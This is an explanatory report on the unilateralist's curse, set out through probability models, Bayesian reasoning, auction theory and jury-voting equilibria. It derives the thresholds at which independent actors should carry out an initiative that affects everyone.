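# Treating others' restraint as evidence: the Bayesian answer to the unilateralist's curse

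## When any one actor can act for everyone

The unilateralist's curse is a problem in group decisions that arises when any one of several actors (people, firms or states) can carry out an initiative that affects everybody. If each actor follows its own estimate of the initiative's value, the most optimistic one in effect decides for all, and the group carries out harmful initiatives too often, even if nobody is selfish or careless.

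Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) illustrate the problem with a climate intervention in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced states could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each state decides separately. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the global average temperature drops by almost one degree. Bostrom and colleagues call any case in which each member of a group can undertake an initiative whatever the others do a "unilateralist situation". A team of scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery is in this situation, as were the landowners who could have brought rabbits to Australia before Thomas Austin did so in 1859.

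The physics of the aerosol case is sound enough, but the politics is more doubtful. According to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo injected about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree over the next two years. Sustained cooling would take decades of repeated injection, and *From Particles to Policy* (2026) rates a lone state's programme as technically conceivable but unlikely to last that long. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the global temperature. The example of the twenty states is therefore best taken as an illustration, not a forecast.

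The illustration also leaves out national self-interest, which matters a great deal in real climate politics. The economist Martin Weitzman wrote of a "free-driver" problem, in which a single country can cool the planet by itself, and a country that suffers badly from heat may want to do so for its own sake, whatever the effect elsewhere. Bostrom and colleagues exclude that motive by assumption. Their actors all care about the common good, and they disagree only because each has fallible evidence about the value of the initiative, which is the same whoever carries it out. This assumption matters because a state that cools the planet to save its own harvests hasn't misjudged anything, so reasoning more carefully about evidence wouldn't stop it.

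### Noisy estimates

The model in the 2016 paper has N actors and an initiative whose true value V may be positive or negative. No actor knows V. Each sees an estimate equal to V plus an independent random error. A naive actor carries out the initiative whenever its own estimate is above zero.

Take an initiative that is in fact harmful, so that V is below zero. A naive actor goes ahead only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate past zero, which means an error greater than −V. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no greater than x. Then a single naive actor holds back with probability F(−V). All N of them hold back with probability F(−V)^N, since the errors are independent, and the chance that at least one acts is

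1 − F(−V)^N.

For numbers, let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and let V = −1, so that the harm is as large as the typical error. The probability that an error exceeds 1 is 15.9%, and that is the risk with a single actor. Here is how the risk grows with the number of actors, with a column for an initiative twice as bad:

| Naive actors | Chance that someone acts, V = −1 | Chance that someone acts, V = −2 |
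|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance of an initiative with V = −1 going ahead passes 50% at four actors. Direct calculation gives 49.9% for four actors, so the chance passes 50% with the fifth, but the difference doesn't affect their argument. With twenty actors, as in the aerosol case, an initiative that five out of six would correctly reject is almost certain to go ahead.

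The group is much less likely to miss a good initiative than to carry out an equally harmful one. If V = +1 and there are five actors, the group misses out only if all five underestimate the value badly enough to hold back, which happens about once in ten thousand times. Each actor's errors are symmetric, but the group is biased toward action because one large enough overestimate causes it, while preventing it takes unanimous underestimates. The average loss from a harmful initiative is the size of its harm times the chance that someone acts. With five naive actors, that loss is greatest for initiatives of value close to −1. Slightly harmful initiatives nearly always go ahead but do little damage, while actors seldom mistake disastrous ones for good.

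As the number of actors, N, grows, the probability that at least one of them mistakenly goes ahead with a harmful initiative approaches 1. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives a short proof. The probability that a single actor correctly holds back, F(−V), is below 1, so the probability that all N do, F(−V)^N, approaches zero. The exception is when errors have a maximum size and the initiative's harm exceeds it, so that no actor could mistake the initiative for a good one.

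This happens even when the actors aren't rash and their errors average out to zero. A single optimist would often go wrong too, but Bostrom and colleagues distinguish that ordinary, correctable bias from the curse. Pessimism reduces the risk, but adding actors raises it again. Suppose every actor underrates every initiative by one unit. An initiative of value −1 then looks to them as one of value −2 would look to unbiased actors, so the right-hand column of the table applies, and with twenty actors the chance of a mistake is still 36.9%.

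The independence of the actors' judgements matters more. Twenty states that rely on the same climate model share its mistakes, and in the extreme case they behave like a single actor, with a risk of 15.9% rather than 96.8%. The formula should therefore use something like the number of separate judgements, which can be much smaller than the number of actors.

Bostrom and colleagues extend the idea to initiatives that others can undo and to those that any one actor can block. If others can undo an initiative, the damage is milder, but they waste resources doing so and may end up in a tug-of-war with whoever keeps restarting it. The same reasoning applies in reverse when any one actor can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so one member's undue pessimism can block a good one.

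### Two signals

Many arguments about the curse are easier to follow in a simpler model, which *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adapts from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's work on jury voting in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). A jury that must be unanimous to convict has a similar structure, since any one juror can prevent a conviction.

In the two-signal model, the initiative is either good or bad, with equal probability. Each actor privately receives a favourable or unfavourable signal, which is correct with probability p, independently of the other actors' signals. Carrying out a bad initiative is as bad as missing a good one, and all actors share the same payoff. A naive actor carries out the initiative if its signal is favourable.

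If p is 0.75 and the initiative is bad, each actor has a 25% chance of a misleading favourable signal. The chance that at least one of N actors gets one is 1 − 0.75^N, which is 58% with three actors and 99% with fifteen. Good initiatives fail only if every actor gets a misleading signal, which happens with probability 1.6% with three actors and practically zero with fifteen.

Averaged over good and bad initiatives, the group's error rate is 25% for one actor deciding alone, 25% for two naive actors, 30% for three, and 49% for fifteen. Fifteen fairly well-informed and public-spirited actors do about as well as a coin toss because at least one of them almost always goes ahead.

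### Prior, signal and likelihood ratio

To see where the naive rule goes wrong, we need to know how much a signal should change an actor's mind, and the standard tool for this is Bayes' rule. An actor starts with a prior, the probability it gives to the initiative being good before it has any evidence of its own. When it receives a signal, it uses Bayes' rule to revise that probability.

Suppose only one initiative in five is good, and signals are right 75% of the time. Out of 100 initiatives, 20 are good and 80 are bad. A favourable signal turns up for 15 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones, so only 15 of the 35 initiatives with favourable signals, or 43%, are good. An actor who took a favourable signal to mean a 75% chance that the initiative is good would be far too confident.

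The same calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the initiative is bad divided by its probability if the initiative is good. An unfavourable signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a favourable one has a ratio of 1/3. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1 that the initiative is bad. The favourable signal multiplies them by 1/3, giving 4 to 3, which is again a 43% chance that the initiative is good.

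Likelihood ratios for independent signals multiply. In the two-signal model, where the odds start even, if one of three actors has a favourable signal and the other two have unfavourable ones, someone who could see all three signals would compute 1/3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1 that the initiative is bad. If the actors are naive, the one with the favourable signal goes ahead anyway, and the group acts against its members' combined evidence. This mix of signals comes up in 28% of cases.

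The naive rule is correct for an actor on its own, though. With even prior odds, a favourable signal makes the initiative 75% likely to be good, so a lone actor should carry it out. The same holds in the noisy-estimate model under the prior that Bostrom and colleagues use for it, in which true values follow a normal distribution around zero with variance 1. If the errors have the same variance, the best guess at V is half the estimate, so it is positive whenever the estimate is. The naive actor's mistake is to use the same rule when others can also act.

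### The winner's curse

Economists found the same problem earlier, in auctions. Some objects have a common value, meaning that they are worth the same to every bidder, though no bidder knows how much. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) gives the example of a raw diamond. Several dealers want to cut it and sell the stones, and they differ only in their guesses about what the stones will fetch. The dealer with the highest guess tends to win. The winner therefore learns that everyone else thought the diamond was worth less, and may well have overpaid.

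Engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield first noticed the effect when bidding for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler and Imas (2025) recount in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* that the engineers saw that the auctions their company won were not a random sample of those it entered. The company won where its geologists had been especially hopeful, and it was usually disappointed by the oil it found there. The geologists' estimates could be right on average across all the tracts and still be too high on average for the tracts the company won. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) quotes the engineers as saying that a bidder should feel "ill" after beating fifty rivals instead of two or three.

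In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson produced the effect in a classroom. They auctioned jars of coins and small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students in 48 sealed-bid auctions. Although the students' average guess at the value was only $5.13, the average winning bid was $10.01. The evidence for the oil leases is more mixed. Thaler cites one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, and another that found profits under different assumptions about discount rates and prices. Even in the second analysis, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding lower.

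The unilateralist's curse is closely parallel. In both cases the highest of several estimates triggers the action, and that estimate is too high on average even when each one is unbiased. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 above the truth, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above it. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on voting which implies that the average judgement of a large group of independent and reasonably competent people tends to be right. In a unilateralist situation, the decision depends on the highest estimate instead of the average.

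The unilateralist's curse differs from the winner's curse in who bears the loss. An overoptimistic bidder loses its own money, which gives it a reason to learn to bid below its estimate (economists call this bid shading). A unilateralist who makes the same mistake imposes the loss on everyone, including the actors that judged correctly.

### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose three solutions to the unilateralist's curse. One is for the actors to pool their information and reasoning before anyone decides. This is the obvious choice when it is possible, but often it isn't. The actors may not know who the others are, and talking may be slow and difficult. If the initiative is to release dangerous information, sharing it with every potential actor may amount to releasing it. Even fully briefed people keep disagreeing.

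Another remedy is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion. The actors might obey an existing law, hold a majority vote, or follow an arbitrary rule such as letting the tallest decide. American microbiologists deferred in this way in 1974, when they agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. Such arrangements can work well, but someone has to set them up and the others have to follow them.

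The rest of this report covers the remaining remedy, in which each actor corrects its own estimate without a vote or any contact with the others. Each actor estimates what the initiative is worth assuming that all the others hold back, because its choice makes a difference only in that case. This requires a rough idea of how many others there are and how good their signals are. The correction generally raises the actor's threshold, the strength of signal above which it carries out the initiative.

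## Why others' restraint counts as evidence before anyone has seen it

The argument for raising the threshold has four steps:

1. The actor's choice changes the outcome only if every other actor holds back. If anyone else goes ahead, the initiative happens regardless.
2. The actor should therefore choose as though every other actor does hold back.
3. If the others judge the initiative on its merits, they are more likely to hold back when it is bad than when it is good.
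4. So the actor needs a stronger favourable signal than it would need if it were the only one able to act.

An actor is decisive when everyone else holds back, because its choice then settles the outcome. Voting theorists call such an actor "pivotal."

Step 1 assumes that one actor is enough and that a second adds nothing. That is roughly true of publishing a dangerous discovery but less true of spraying aerosols, since two states would cool the planet more than one. The step also fails if someone can still stop the initiative later. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages at which side effects can be caught and the drug stopped.

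Step 2 can look strange, because the actor may think it quite unlikely that everyone else will hold back. Counting cases shows why the step is sound. Take five actors in the two-signal model, with signals that are right 75% of the time, and suppose that four of them are naive. Here is what happens, on average, over 10,000 occasions on which the fifth actor has a favourable signal:

| | Initiative is good | Initiative is bad |
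|---|---|---|
| At least one other actor goes ahead | 7,471 | 1,709 |
| All four others hold back | 29 | 791 |

In the top row, the initiative happens whatever the fifth actor does. The fifth actor's choice matters only in the bottom row, which covers 8% of cases. There, acting on the signal brings about 29 good initiatives and 791 bad ones.

The actor doesn't need to know which row it is in. If someone else goes ahead, holding back makes no difference, and if nobody else does, holding back is better on average. Decision theorists call this the sure-thing principle. Someone who would make the same choice whether or not an event occurs should make that choice without knowing whether it occurs.

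Unlike the first two steps, step 3 is a claim about what the other actors are like. In the example it holds because each naive actor is three times as likely to hold back from a bad initiative as from a good one. If the others hold back because they lack money or haven't noticed the opportunity, their restraint is much weaker evidence, and the argument may give the actor little reason to change its behaviour.

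### The proof that naive behaviour is not an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no actor can do better by changing only its own. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses the argument above to prove that everyone behaving naively is not an equilibrium in the two-signal model.

Suppose that all N actors are naive, and consider one that has a favourable signal. It is decisive only if the other N − 1 actors all have unfavourable signals. If the initiative is good, the chance of this combination is p(1 − p)^(N−1), since its own signal is right and all the others are wrong. If the initiative is bad, the chance is (1 − p)p^(N−1). Good and bad initiatives are equally common, so Bayes' rule gives the probability that the initiative is good as

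p(1 − p)^(N−1) / [p(1 − p)^(N−1) + (1 − p)p^(N−1)] = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(N−2)).

The exponent is N − 2 because the actor's own favourable signal cancels one of the N − 1 unfavourable ones. With p = 0.75 and five actors, three unfavourable signals remain. Each multiplies the odds against the initiative by 3, so the odds are 27 to 1 against and the chance that it is good is 3.6%. With three actors the chance is 25%, and with fifteen it is less than one in a million.

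With three or more actors, the probability that acting is right is always below 50%. Since both errors are equally bad, an actor with a favourable signal would do better to hold back. A naive actor acts anyway, so naive behaviour by everyone can't be an equilibrium. With two actors, the signals cancel out and the probability is exactly 50%, so the actor has no reason to prefer either choice. This is why two naive actors make mistakes exactly as often as one actor alone.

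The size of the effect depends on how well informed the others are. If signals are right only 60% of the time, the chance that the initiative is good rises from 3.6% to 23% with five actors. An actor who thinks the others are poor judges should give their restraint less weight.

The result doesn't depend much on everyone starting with the same prior. Bostrom and colleagues call the assumption of identical priors problematic, but according to the post, dropping it does not quite bring the curse back, especially if signals are accurate. Suppose one actor starts out 90% sure that the initiative is good, while the four others start at 50% and are naive. A favourable signal raises the first actor's confidence to 96%, but if all the others hold back, the chance that the initiative is good is still only 25%.

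The same thing happens when signals are a matter of degree. In the noisy-estimate model, with the prior from the 2016 paper, an actor with an estimate of 2 should expect the initiative to be worth 1. If four other actors, all naive, hold back, the expected value falls to −0.3. An estimate two standard deviations above zero is therefore not enough to justify acting, and the actor would need one of about 3.3.

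### Bid shading and strategic voting

Auction theorists had already worked out how far a bidder should shade its bid. As Bostrom and colleagues explain, a rational bidder bids what the object would be worth on the assumption that its bid wins, which is less than its own estimate. (A bidder that wants to make a profit may bid lower still.)

Suppose five firms are bidding for an oil tract. Their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $1 million, and none of them had much idea of the value beforehand. One firm estimates that the tract is worth $10 million. If it wins against similar firms, its estimate was the highest of the five and therefore, on average, $1.16 million too high. So it should bid as if the tract were worth about $8.84 million, or about $8.13 million if there were twenty firms. It can work this out before the bids are opened.

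In voting theory, the idea undermined the assumption, made in most proofs of Condorcet's jury theorem, that people vote "sincerely", each for whatever their own evidence favours. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that sincere voting by everyone is not an equilibrium in its model, even though all the voters want the better alternative to win. A voter who cares about the result has to consider the circumstances in which their vote would change it.

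Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1999), in *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting*, illustrate this with a jury of three that must be unanimous to convict. Each juror has a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and is willing to convict if the probability of guilt is above 70%. If the other two vote sincerely, a juror whose signal points to innocence affects the verdict only when both of them vote to convict, which means that two of the three signals point to guilt. The probability of guilt is then 80%, so she should vote to convict, against her own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer write that she should assume the others have voted to convict "even if she thinks that event unlikely", and in this example its probability is 16%.

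This is the blocking version of the unilateralist's problem, so a juror who wants to prevent a conviction needs stronger evidence than she would if she were deciding alone. In a related result, the "swing voter's curse", a poorly informed voter may do better to abstain than to vote for the candidate she slightly prefers. According to teaching notes from MIT, the name is a pun on the winner's curse, which is another link with auctions.

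Voting theorists have also found conditions under which people still vote sincerely. Acharya and Meirowitz (2017), in *Sincere voting in large elections*, reversed Austen-Smith and Banks's finding by adding some voters who have no evidence either way and uncertainty about how common they are. The expected number of such voters can be tiny. This result is about elections, so it doesn't carry over directly to cases in which one actor is enough to bring about the outcome. But it shows that conclusions about decisive voters can depend heavily on small assumptions about what the other voters know.

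### Supposing, observing and deferring

It is easy to confuse supposing that everyone else holds back with observing that they have done so, or with deferring to their opinions.

An actor learns about the others by seeing them hold back, but not by supposing that it is decisive. Say the five actors in the example choose one after another, and the first four are naive and hold back. The fifth can conclude that all four had unfavourable signals. Even if its own signal is favourable, it should put the chance that the initiative is good at 3.6%. Without seeing the others' choices, it would have put the chance at 75%, but it should still have held back.

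Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, studied votes that must be unanimous to pass a proposal. They proved that essentially the same equilibria exist whether people vote at once or one after another, in any order. The result applies to the unilateralist's curse if we treat holding back as a vote to leave things as they are, which succeeds only if everyone votes for it. An actor's choice is then decisive only if everyone else holds back, and an actor that already supposes this gains nothing useful from seeing that some of them have. In this model each actor gets one turn, and the result may not hold if actors can wait and reconsider.

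Dekel and Piccione also distinguish their result from herding, in which people copy those who chose before them. In herding models, each person's choice determines only their own outcome, so the first to choose has only their own signal to go on. When the actors share a single outcome, the first can already consider what the later actors' restraint would imply about their signals.

Deferring to other people's opinions requires knowing what they are. The best-known result on this is Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem. Aumann proved that if rational people have the same prior and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the probabilities, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

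*Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) discusses a version of the theorem for actions, along with objections to the concepts it relies on. This version applies to like-minded people, who would all do the same thing given the same information. If they follow the sure-thing principle and their actions are common knowledge, they must all take the same action. Under those conditions, one actor couldn't go ahead while four like-minded actors held back.

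If the theorem's conditions hold, everyone ends up with the same estimate and the curse disappears. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that whatever makes it hard to share data can also make it hard for everyone's honest estimates to become common knowledge. An agent can suppose that their own choice is decisive without anyone announcing an estimate.

The two methods can also lead to different choices. Suppose three of the five actors have favourable signals and two have unfavourable ones. If they all announce their estimates, everyone can work out the signals and conclude that the initiative is 75% likely to be good, so they should go ahead. An actor that can't hear the others and believes they are naive should hold back even if its own signal is favourable. Its restraint does no harm here, because the other two actors with favourable signals go ahead anyway.

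### Believing that an initiative is good and not carrying it out

Most descriptions of the remedy make it sound like a change of belief. Armstrong writes in his 2016 reply that actors should lower their estimates of the project's benefit, as bidders do in an auction. Bostrom and colleagues likewise group it with information-sharing, as a method in which people defer to the group when forming beliefs. They reserve the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" for a different remedy, deferring to a group decision.

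An actor that supposes it is decisive doesn't have to change its belief about the initiative, though. It believes that the initiative is 75% likely to be good, and that it would be 3.6% likely to be good if everyone else held back. These beliefs are consistent, and the actor held both before it thought about what to do. Supposing that it is decisive only gives it a reason to base its decision on the second.

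Suppose someone offers the actor a bet that the initiative is good, which later research will settle whether or not anybody goes ahead. The actor should put its chance of winning at 75%. If the bet is called off whenever another actor goes ahead, the actor should use 3.6% instead. Carrying out the initiative is like the second bet, because the actor's decision makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead.

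Suppose that the same five actors hold a majority vote instead. One actor's vote now matters only if the others split two against two. In that case, if everyone votes according to their signals, the others' evidence cancels out, and an actor with a favourable signal should vote in favour. Feddersen and Pesendorfer make the same point about majority voting on their jury of three. The actor has the same evidence and the same 75% belief under both rules, so its beliefs can't explain why it should vote for the initiative under one rule and refrain from carrying it out under the other.

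If the actors later get a chance to talk, each should report what its own evidence suggests, without the correction. If all five lowered their stated estimates because others might have acted, the group could reject an initiative that most of them had good evidence for. The correction is for actors deciding separately, so they no longer need it once they pool their evidence.

Pessimism about a project can also be compatible with going ahead. Armstrong observes that an entrepreneur with an unpopular idea should expect to fail, yet it may be good for society that such people try.

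### When the others reason the same way

The proof against naive behaviour shows that one actor should hold back if all the others are naive. But the others may know the argument too, and if they all decide to hold back whatever their signals, an actor can learn nothing from their restraint about whether the initiative is good. An actor with a favourable signal is then back to a 75% chance that it is good, and should go ahead. But if every actor reasons like this, they are all naive again, and each should hold back. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes this cycle.

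The others might also do something in between, and act on a favourable signal only some of the time. This table gives the chance that the initiative is good, for an actor that has a favourable signal and supposes that the four others hold back:

| How often each other actor acts on a favourable signal | Chance that the initiative is good |
|---|---|
| Always | 3.6% |
| 75% of the time | 20% |
| 50% of the time | 44% |
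| 25% of the time | 63% |
| Never | 75% |

The more cautious the others are, the weaker the evidence their restraint provides against acting. If they act on half of their favourable signals, an actor should hold back, but if they act on only a quarter, it should go ahead. Neither "always act on a favourable signal" nor "never act" can be the right rule for everybody.

The noisy-estimate model has the same problem, with larger swings. If the four others act on any estimate above zero, the fifth's best threshold is about 3.3. If the others also adopt 3.3, they almost never act, and the fifth's best threshold falls to about 0.03. If the others adopt 0.03, the fifth's best threshold rises above 3 again. An actor that reasons only one step ahead of the others will therefore be far too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on what it assumes about them.

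The circle doesn't arise if one favourable signal wouldn't justify acting even for an actor deciding alone. Feddersen and Pesendorfer consider a jury of twelve in which one vote is enough to convict. Each juror wants to be 90% sure of guilt, but her signal is right only 80% of the time. If the others all vote to acquit whatever their signals, a juror whose signal points to guilt is only 80% sure, so she votes to acquit too. No juror has a reason to change her vote, and the jury never convicts.

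In the two-signal model, by contrast, a lone actor should act on a favourable signal, so universal restraint isn't stable. The actors need a symmetric equilibrium, a rule that each would still want to follow if all the others followed it. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when identical actors can't communicate, the best rule they could all share is such an equilibrium.

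## The threshold when everyone reasons this way

Armstrong showed that a stable shared rule exists, but not what form it takes. In the two-signal model, all favourable signals are equally strong, so the rule can only set the probability of acting on one. In the noisy-estimate model, the rule is a threshold on the estimate. The same condition determines both the probability and the threshold. An actor on the borderline must find acting and holding back equally good, assuming that all the others follow the same rule and hold back.

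### Acting on some favourable signals

Suppose every actor holds back after an unfavourable signal and acts on a favourable one with probability q. To find q, consider one actor with a favourable signal.

1. If the initiative is good, each other actor gets a favourable signal with probability p and acts on it with probability q. It therefore holds back with probability 1 − pq.
2. If the initiative is bad, each other actor gets a misleading favourable signal with probability 1 − p, so it holds back with probability 1 − (1 − p)q.
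3. The restraint of all N − 1 others multiplies the odds that the initiative is good by [(1 − pq) / (1 − (1 − p)q)]^(N−1). This is less than 1, so it counts against acting.
4. The actor's own favourable signal multiplies the same odds by p/(1 − p).
5. The prior odds are even and both errors cost the same, so the actor is indifferent when these two factors multiply to exactly 1.

The actor has to be indifferent because it would otherwise always act on a favourable signal or never do so, and neither can be the rule for everybody once there are three or more actors. Taking the (N − 1)th root of the condition in step 5 gives (1 − pq) / (1 − (1 − p)q) = r, where r = ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(N−1)). Solving for q gives

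q = (1 − r) / (p − (1 − p)r).

With p = 0.75 and five actors, r is the fourth root of 1/3, or 0.76, and q = 0.24/0.56 = 0.43. The probability falls quickly as the number of actors grows:

| Number of actors | Chance of acting on a favourable signal (p = 0.75) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 15 | 15% |
| 20 | 11% |

When signals are right 75% of the time, the probability for three or more actors is close to 2.2 divided by the number of actors.

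In equilibrium, the restraint of all the others together is exactly as strong evidence against the initiative as one unfavourable signal, however many others there are. The restraint of four naive actors multiplies the odds against the initiative by 81. If the four act on only 43% of their favourable signals, each one's restraint multiplies the odds by 1.32, and together they multiply them by 3, which just cancels the fifth actor's favourable signal. If the fifth actor's signal is unfavourable instead, the odds are 9 to 1 against the initiative, so it has no reason to act.

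The accuracy of the signals has little effect on q. With five actors, q is 40% if signals are right 60% of the time and 50% if they are right 90% of the time. More accurate signals make the others' restraint stronger evidence, but they also strengthen the actor's own signal, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

The relative harm of the two errors matters much more. If carrying out a bad initiative is twice as harmful as missing a good one, an actor should act only if the initiative is at least two-thirds likely to be good. With five actors and 75% signals, q then falls from 43% to 18%. If carrying out a bad initiative is three times as harmful, q falls to zero, because even a lone actor with a favourable signal would be indifferent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that naive behaviour can be an equilibrium if missing a good initiative is bad enough. With three actors,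 the initiative is 25% likely to be good if one signal is favourable and the other two are not. That is enough to justify acting if missing a good initiative is four times as harmful as carrying out a bad one.

### The jury version

The formula comes from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 model of juries. Their jury convicts only if every juror votes to convict, just as an initiative stays undone only if every actor holds back. The rest of the translation follows from that:

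| Jury that must be unanimous to convict | Unilateralist situation |
|---|---|
| The defendant is guilty | The initiative is bad |
| The defendant is innocent | The initiative is good |
| A juror votes to convict | An actor holds back |
| A juror votes to acquit | An actor carries out the initiative |
| The jury convicts an innocent person | The actors miss a good initiative |
| The jury acquits a guilty person | The actors carry out a bad initiative |

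Jurors whose signals point to guilt always vote to convict, just as actors with unfavourable signals always hold back. Jurors whose signals point to innocence randomise. On a jury of five with signals that are 75% accurate, such a juror votes to acquit 43% of the time and to convict, against her own evidence, 57% of the time.

The translation can be confusing because people usually think of a unanimity rule as cautious, and it does protect defendants if jurors vote sincerely. But it also gives each juror a veto over conviction, and jurors who understand this use it sparingly. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that a unanimous jury may even become more likely to convict an innocent defendant as it grows. Similarly, as a group of potential unilateralists grows, it may become more likely that nobody carries out a good initiative.

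### A threshold for noisy estimates

The noisy-estimate model is closer to most real decisions, since evidence usually varies in strength. Take two actors, with the prior and the errors both having variance 1. Suppose one actor has an estimate of t and the other holds back whenever its own estimate is below s. The first actor can work out what the initiative is worth, on average, if the other holds back:

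1. If it could see both estimates, its best guess at the value would be their sum divided by 3. (The prior counts as a third estimate, equal to zero.)
2. It can't see the other's estimate, but its own leads it to expect one of about t/2, with a standard deviation of √1.5, or 1.22.
3. Supposing that the other holds back means supposing that this estimate is below s, which lowers its expected value. For a normal distribution, the new average is t/2 − 1.22·φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (s − t/2)/1.22. Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the probability of a result below z.
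4. Adding t and dividing by 3 gives the expected value of the initiative, t/2 − 0.408·φ(z)/Φ(z).

The first actor is indifferent when this is zero, so its best threshold satisfies t = 0.816·φ(z)/Φ(z). In the symmetric equilibrium the other actor uses the same threshold, so s = t and z = 0.408t. The condition becomes

t = 0.816·φ(0.408t)/Φ(0.408t).

The solution is t = 0.54, the figure Bostrom and colleagues report for two actors. If an actor's estimate is 0.54 and the other holds back, the first should expect the other's estimate to average −0.54. The two estimates cancel, so the initiative's expected value is zero.

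An actor with an estimate of 0.27 should hold back. From that estimate alone, it expects the initiative to be worth 0.14, but if the other actor holds back, it expects a loss of 0.11 from going ahead.

The right threshold depends heavily on what the other actor does. The same equation gives the best reply to each kind of behaviour:

| What the other actor does | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| Acts on any estimate above 0 (naive) | 0.84 |
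| Acts on any estimate above 0.54 (also corrects) | 0.54 |
| Never acts | 0 |

As in the two-signal model, when the other actor is more cautious, its restraint is weaker evidence against acting, so the best threshold is lower.

Two actors can reach the equilibrium by reasoning about each other's reasoning. If the other is naive, the best threshold is 0.84. If the other has worked that out and uses 0.84, the best threshold falls to 0.41. The next steps give 0.61 and 0.51, and the thresholds converge to 0.54. With five actors, the best threshold keeps jumping between roughly zero and more than 3, so they have to solve for the equilibrium directly.

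In larger groups too, an actor at the threshold has an estimate just high enough to offset the sum of the estimates it expects the others to have, given that they all hold back. Bostrom and colleagues give a threshold of 1 for four actors. Solving the same condition gives 0.82 for three actors and 1.13 for five. The five-actor threshold is far below the 3.3 that would be best against four naive actors, because actors that already require 1.13 often hold back from good initiatives too.

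These figures assume that every actor knows the prior and the size of the errors, and knows that the errors are independent and that the others follow the same rule.

### Why the best shared rule is an equilibrium

Bostrom and colleagues define their threshold as the one that gives the group the best expected result if everyone uses it, rather than as an equilibrium. The two coincide, which is a little surprising because individuals would often rather break a rule that is good for the group.

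They coincide here because raising the group's shared threshold slightly changes the outcome only when one actor's estimate falls between the old and new thresholds and all the others' estimates fall below the old one. In those cases, an actor at the threshold is decisive. If the initiative's expected value in those cases is positive, the group should lower its threshold, and if it is negative, the group should raise it. At the best threshold the expected value is zero, which is also the condition for an individual actor to be indifferent.

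Armstrong's 2012 theorem establishes this for a wider class of situations. His actors have identical preferences, can't communicate, and are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence. There is a finite list of things they might observe, and a strategy gives the probability of holding back after each observation. His proof runs roughly as follows:

1. The initiative stays undone only if every actor holds back, and the probability of that is the product of the individual probabilities. If the others' strategies stay fixed, the expected payoff is therefore linear in any one actor's strategy: a change half as large has half the effect.
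2. Suppose that everyone follows the best shared rule, and that one actor could still gain by switching to another strategy. By step 1, it would also gain by moving a small part of the way there.
3. The actors are identical, so each of them would gain as much from the same small move. If all of them made it, the total gain would be about N times as large. The moves also affect one another, but this effect shrinks faster than the gain as the moves get smaller.
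4. All the actors making the same small move amounts to adopting a new shared rule, which would be better than the best one. This is a contradiction, so no actor could have gained by switching.

The proof works for any rule that small shared changes can't improve, even if a very different rule would be better. It also assumes that everyone wants the same thing, because step 3 requires that a change that helps the actor making it also helps everyone else. That step would fail if, for example, a state wanted to cool the planet to protect its own harvests.

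In *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, McLennan (1998) concluded more generally that when voters share a goal but have different information, a set of strategies that is best for the group is an equilibrium, since anyone who could improve on it alone would improve it for everyone. If sincere voting leads a group to good decisions, some equilibrium must therefore do at least as well. The guarantee is less impressive in a unilateralist situation, where naive behaviour leads to bad decisions, but actors who choose the best shared rule will still be no worse off than if they had all stayed naive.

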